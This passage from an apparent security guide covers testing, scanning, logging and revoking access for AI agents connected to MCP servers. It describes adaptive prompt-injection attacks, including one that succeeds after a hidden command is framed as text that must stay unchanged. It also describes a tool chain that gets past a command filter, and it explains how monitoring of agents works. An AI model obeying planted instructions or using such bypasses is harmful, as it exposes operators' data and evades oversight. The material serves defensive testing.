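An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time is still a risk if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the probability of success per attempt. At 1% per attempt, this is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A team that saw no successful attacks in 300 test runs therefore cannot rule out an attack that would probably succeed within 100 attempts.

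The 300 runs are also seldom independent. If testers used ten planted texts 30 times each, they learned a lot about those ten texts but little about other wordings. In the extreme case, if each text either always works or never does, the test amounts to ten runs, and a failure rate of about 26% remains plausible.

Even these figures understate the risk from adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure instead of drawing another text at random. Sun and colleagues measured how much feedback helps, using a program that wrote prompts to make an agent trigger flaws in 130 servers known to be vulnerable. The program succeeded against 120 servers when it developed the prompts that had come closest to working, compared with 77 when it chose which prompts to develop at random.

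In one case, the agent kept rewriting an argument that contained a hidden command. The attack succeeded in the eighth round, after the program presented the argument as text that must stay exactly as written. A tester who stopped after three rounds would have recorded no failure. The program could read the server's code and watch it run. An outsider usually can't do this on the company's own systems, but anyone can download an open-source server and practise on it.

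Testers should therefore rewrite planted texts that the agent doesn't follow and try again, and they should report how many attempts they allowed. No practical number of runs can show that an agent will never follow planted text, so it is also worth replacing the model with a script that obeys every planted instruction and checking that the role, the network limits and the verifier still prevent serious harm.

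The deployment is ready when all the fixed checks pass, the agent completes enough ordinary tasks to be worth supervising, and the team can accept the worst outcome from testing with a script that obeys every instruction it receives.

### What scanners and testing guides can find

Automatic scanners look for flaws in a server's code or behaviour. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several designs, including one that uses separate agents to attack a server, look up related threats and write a report. It also presents AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, where several of the paper's authors work. The paper describes plugins that other developers can add and a web interface that needs little configuration. It reports no detection rate.

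In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AI-Infra-Guard and other scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw in an isolated virtual machine.

| Scanner | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP (Zha and colleagues' own) | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.7% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
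| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Some unconfirmed reports may be real, because the researchers could not always set up the accounts or storage that a server needed. The share of reports confirmed doesn't measure how many flaws a scanner missed. Together, AI-Infra-Guard and SCAN-MCP found 148 confirmed flaws in single tools. AI-Infra-Guard found 47% of them and SCAN-MCP found 71%. Only 27 were found by both, so a team can find more flaws by running both scanners than by running either alone.

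Sun and colleagues tested scanners on their 130 vulnerable servers. MCPSafetyScanner, the multi-agent design from the survey, missed 83, and Cisco's scanner missed 95. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

Most scanners also examine one tool at a time. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server whose command tool rejects any command containing `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can use the server's file-writing tool to save a script containing `rm`, then have the command tool run it. SCAN-MCP found 19 confirmed chains of this kind across nine of the 100 servers, while AI-Infra-Guard, Semgrep and Cisco's scanner reported none. However, SCAN-MCP only checks combinations of tools within a single server, so it would not warn about connecting the lakehouse and a web fetcher to the same host.

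A scanner can be more reliable for some vulnerabilities than for others. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) checked a sample of a pattern-based scanner's findings by hand and found that 79% were correct for token passthrough but only 17% for command injection. A team could let token passthrough findings block a release automatically and have someone investigate command injection findings.

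MCP-Guard, a different project from MCPGuard, filters text while an agent is running and does not scan servers for bugs. In tests reported in *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025), its pattern rules caught only 39% of attacks, while a trained detector classified 96% of samples correctly. The detector's training and test samples came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle attacks adapted to the filter.

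Testing guides cover more deployment-specific problems. PortSwigger's lesson shows testers how to send their own requests to a server with Burp Suite, and includes practice exercises. TrustedSec, a company that tests customers' AI systems, has a similar guide, *MCP in Burp Suite From Enumeration to Targeted Exploitation*. A tester using Burp Suite can find that an analyst's token opens the payroll table, which a code scanner can't identify as an error. But the guides concentrate on the server, so the team still has to test how its agent responds to planted text.

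### What to log

WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, warns that most MCP servers log nothing by default, and that ordinary application logs do not give a complete picture of what an agent did. The host or gateway should write a record for every call, including those it refuses:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T06:12:09Z",
  "call": "c-0009",
  "repair": "taxi-1204",
  "user": "engineer-17",
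  "agent": { "name": "repair-agent", "model": "model-2026-11", "prompt": "v14" },
  "credential": { "id": "tok-88", "role": "taxi-repair", "scopes": ["jobs:read", "tables:read"] },
  "tool": { "server": "lakehouse 4.2.1", "name": "run_query", "definition": "sha256:9c1e..." },
  "arguments": { "sql": "SELECT * FROM bank_details", "branch": "main" },
  "data_read_before": ["c-0007 get_job_logs taxi-run-2", "c-0008 run_query trips"],
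  "result": { "status": "refused", "reason": "role cannot read table" }
}
```

An investigator who finds this query can see that the agent had just read a job log and the trips table. They can then look there for the passenger's comment and search for other repairs in which the agent read the same rows. The `data_read_before` field lists everything the agent had read, because nobody can reliably tell which text caused the model's choice. The hash of the tool's definition shows which description the model received, even if the server has changed it since.

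The log should include the credential's identifier because the user's name alone can be misleading, as it is after token passthrough. If the agent writes code, the log should include a record of each call inside the script, not just one for `execute`.

The agent must not be able to edit the log of its tool calls. The team should keep passwords and tokens out of the log, and can store a hash and a reference instead of a full result that contains personal data. Logged arguments may also contain an attacker's text, which could reach another agent if someone asks it to summarize the log.

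### Signs of misuse

| Sign in the log | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| A query on a table unrelated to the repair, soon after reading outside text | The agent is following a planted instruction |
| Several refused calls in a row | The agent or an attacker is looking for a way around a limit |
| A call to a tool that was not in the agent's list | Someone is calling the server directly |
| A handle from another repair | Someone planted or stole it |
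| Long text or table rows in a call to an outside service | Data is leaving |
| Calls when no repair is open, or from an unfamiliar machine | Someone has stolen the token |
| Approvals within a second of the question | Nobody is reading them |

Most of these warning signs also have innocent causes. An agent may query an unexpected table because the fault it is investigating began there. If a rule flags 1% of harmless calls and the company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, the team gets 100 false alarms daily and will soon stop reading them. A decoy table that no legitimate task uses gives a much clearer signal, because almost any attempt to read it deserves investigation.

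*MCPGuard* describes monitoring systems that raise an alert when a call exceeds its token's scopes or a tool's definition lacks a valid signature, and others that count requests per token. Such rules can also block the call, which is better when it would send an email or make a payment that can't be undone.

### Revoking access

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of the German web host Mittwald, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. A stolen token works without a password, so changing passwords may not lock an attacker out.

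WorkOS recommends short, task-specific access that a team can revoke for one agent or one service without disturbing the rest. This is impossible if several agents share a service account. For the repair agent, the team should take these steps in order:

1. Disable the agent's role on the platform and stop the host from starting new runs.
2. Revoke its access and refresh tokens, and any API keys it used.
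3. Cancel running jobs, pending approvals and scheduled messages, and block merges from its branches.
4. Replace any password or key that the agent could have read.
5. Keep the branches and logs for the investigation.

Disabling the role comes first because some servers check access tokens without contacting the authorization server, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. Cancelling jobs is a separate step because a pipeline that has already started may run under its own account. The team should rehearse these steps before launch by revoking access during a test repair and timing how long calls keep succeeding.

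### When to test again

A test result applies to the combination of model, tools, permissions and servers that the team tested.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or system prompt | Ordinary tasks and planted instructions |
| Tool description or schema | Ordinary tasks and planted instructions |
| Scope or role | Forbidden calls and the obedient script |
| Added server | Everything, with all servers connected |
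| Server software, SDK or gateway | Forbidden calls and handles |
| Verifier or data contract | Bad branches |

The SDK belongs on the list because the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities collected in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) were in clients and SDKs as well as servers. A company can therefore introduce a flaw through the SDK without changing its own code.

Third-party servers can change without notice. Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in MCP's public registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. In 4.2%, the server moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, but clients can't tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a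 takeover.

The registry does not record tool definitions, so the team has to rely on its own pinning. Because pinning does not cover a remote server's code, the team should also retest remote servers on a schedule. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers over the internet and measured 41.6% turnover in three days among the servers it could find. Even a recent public scan may therefore describe servers that no longer exist.
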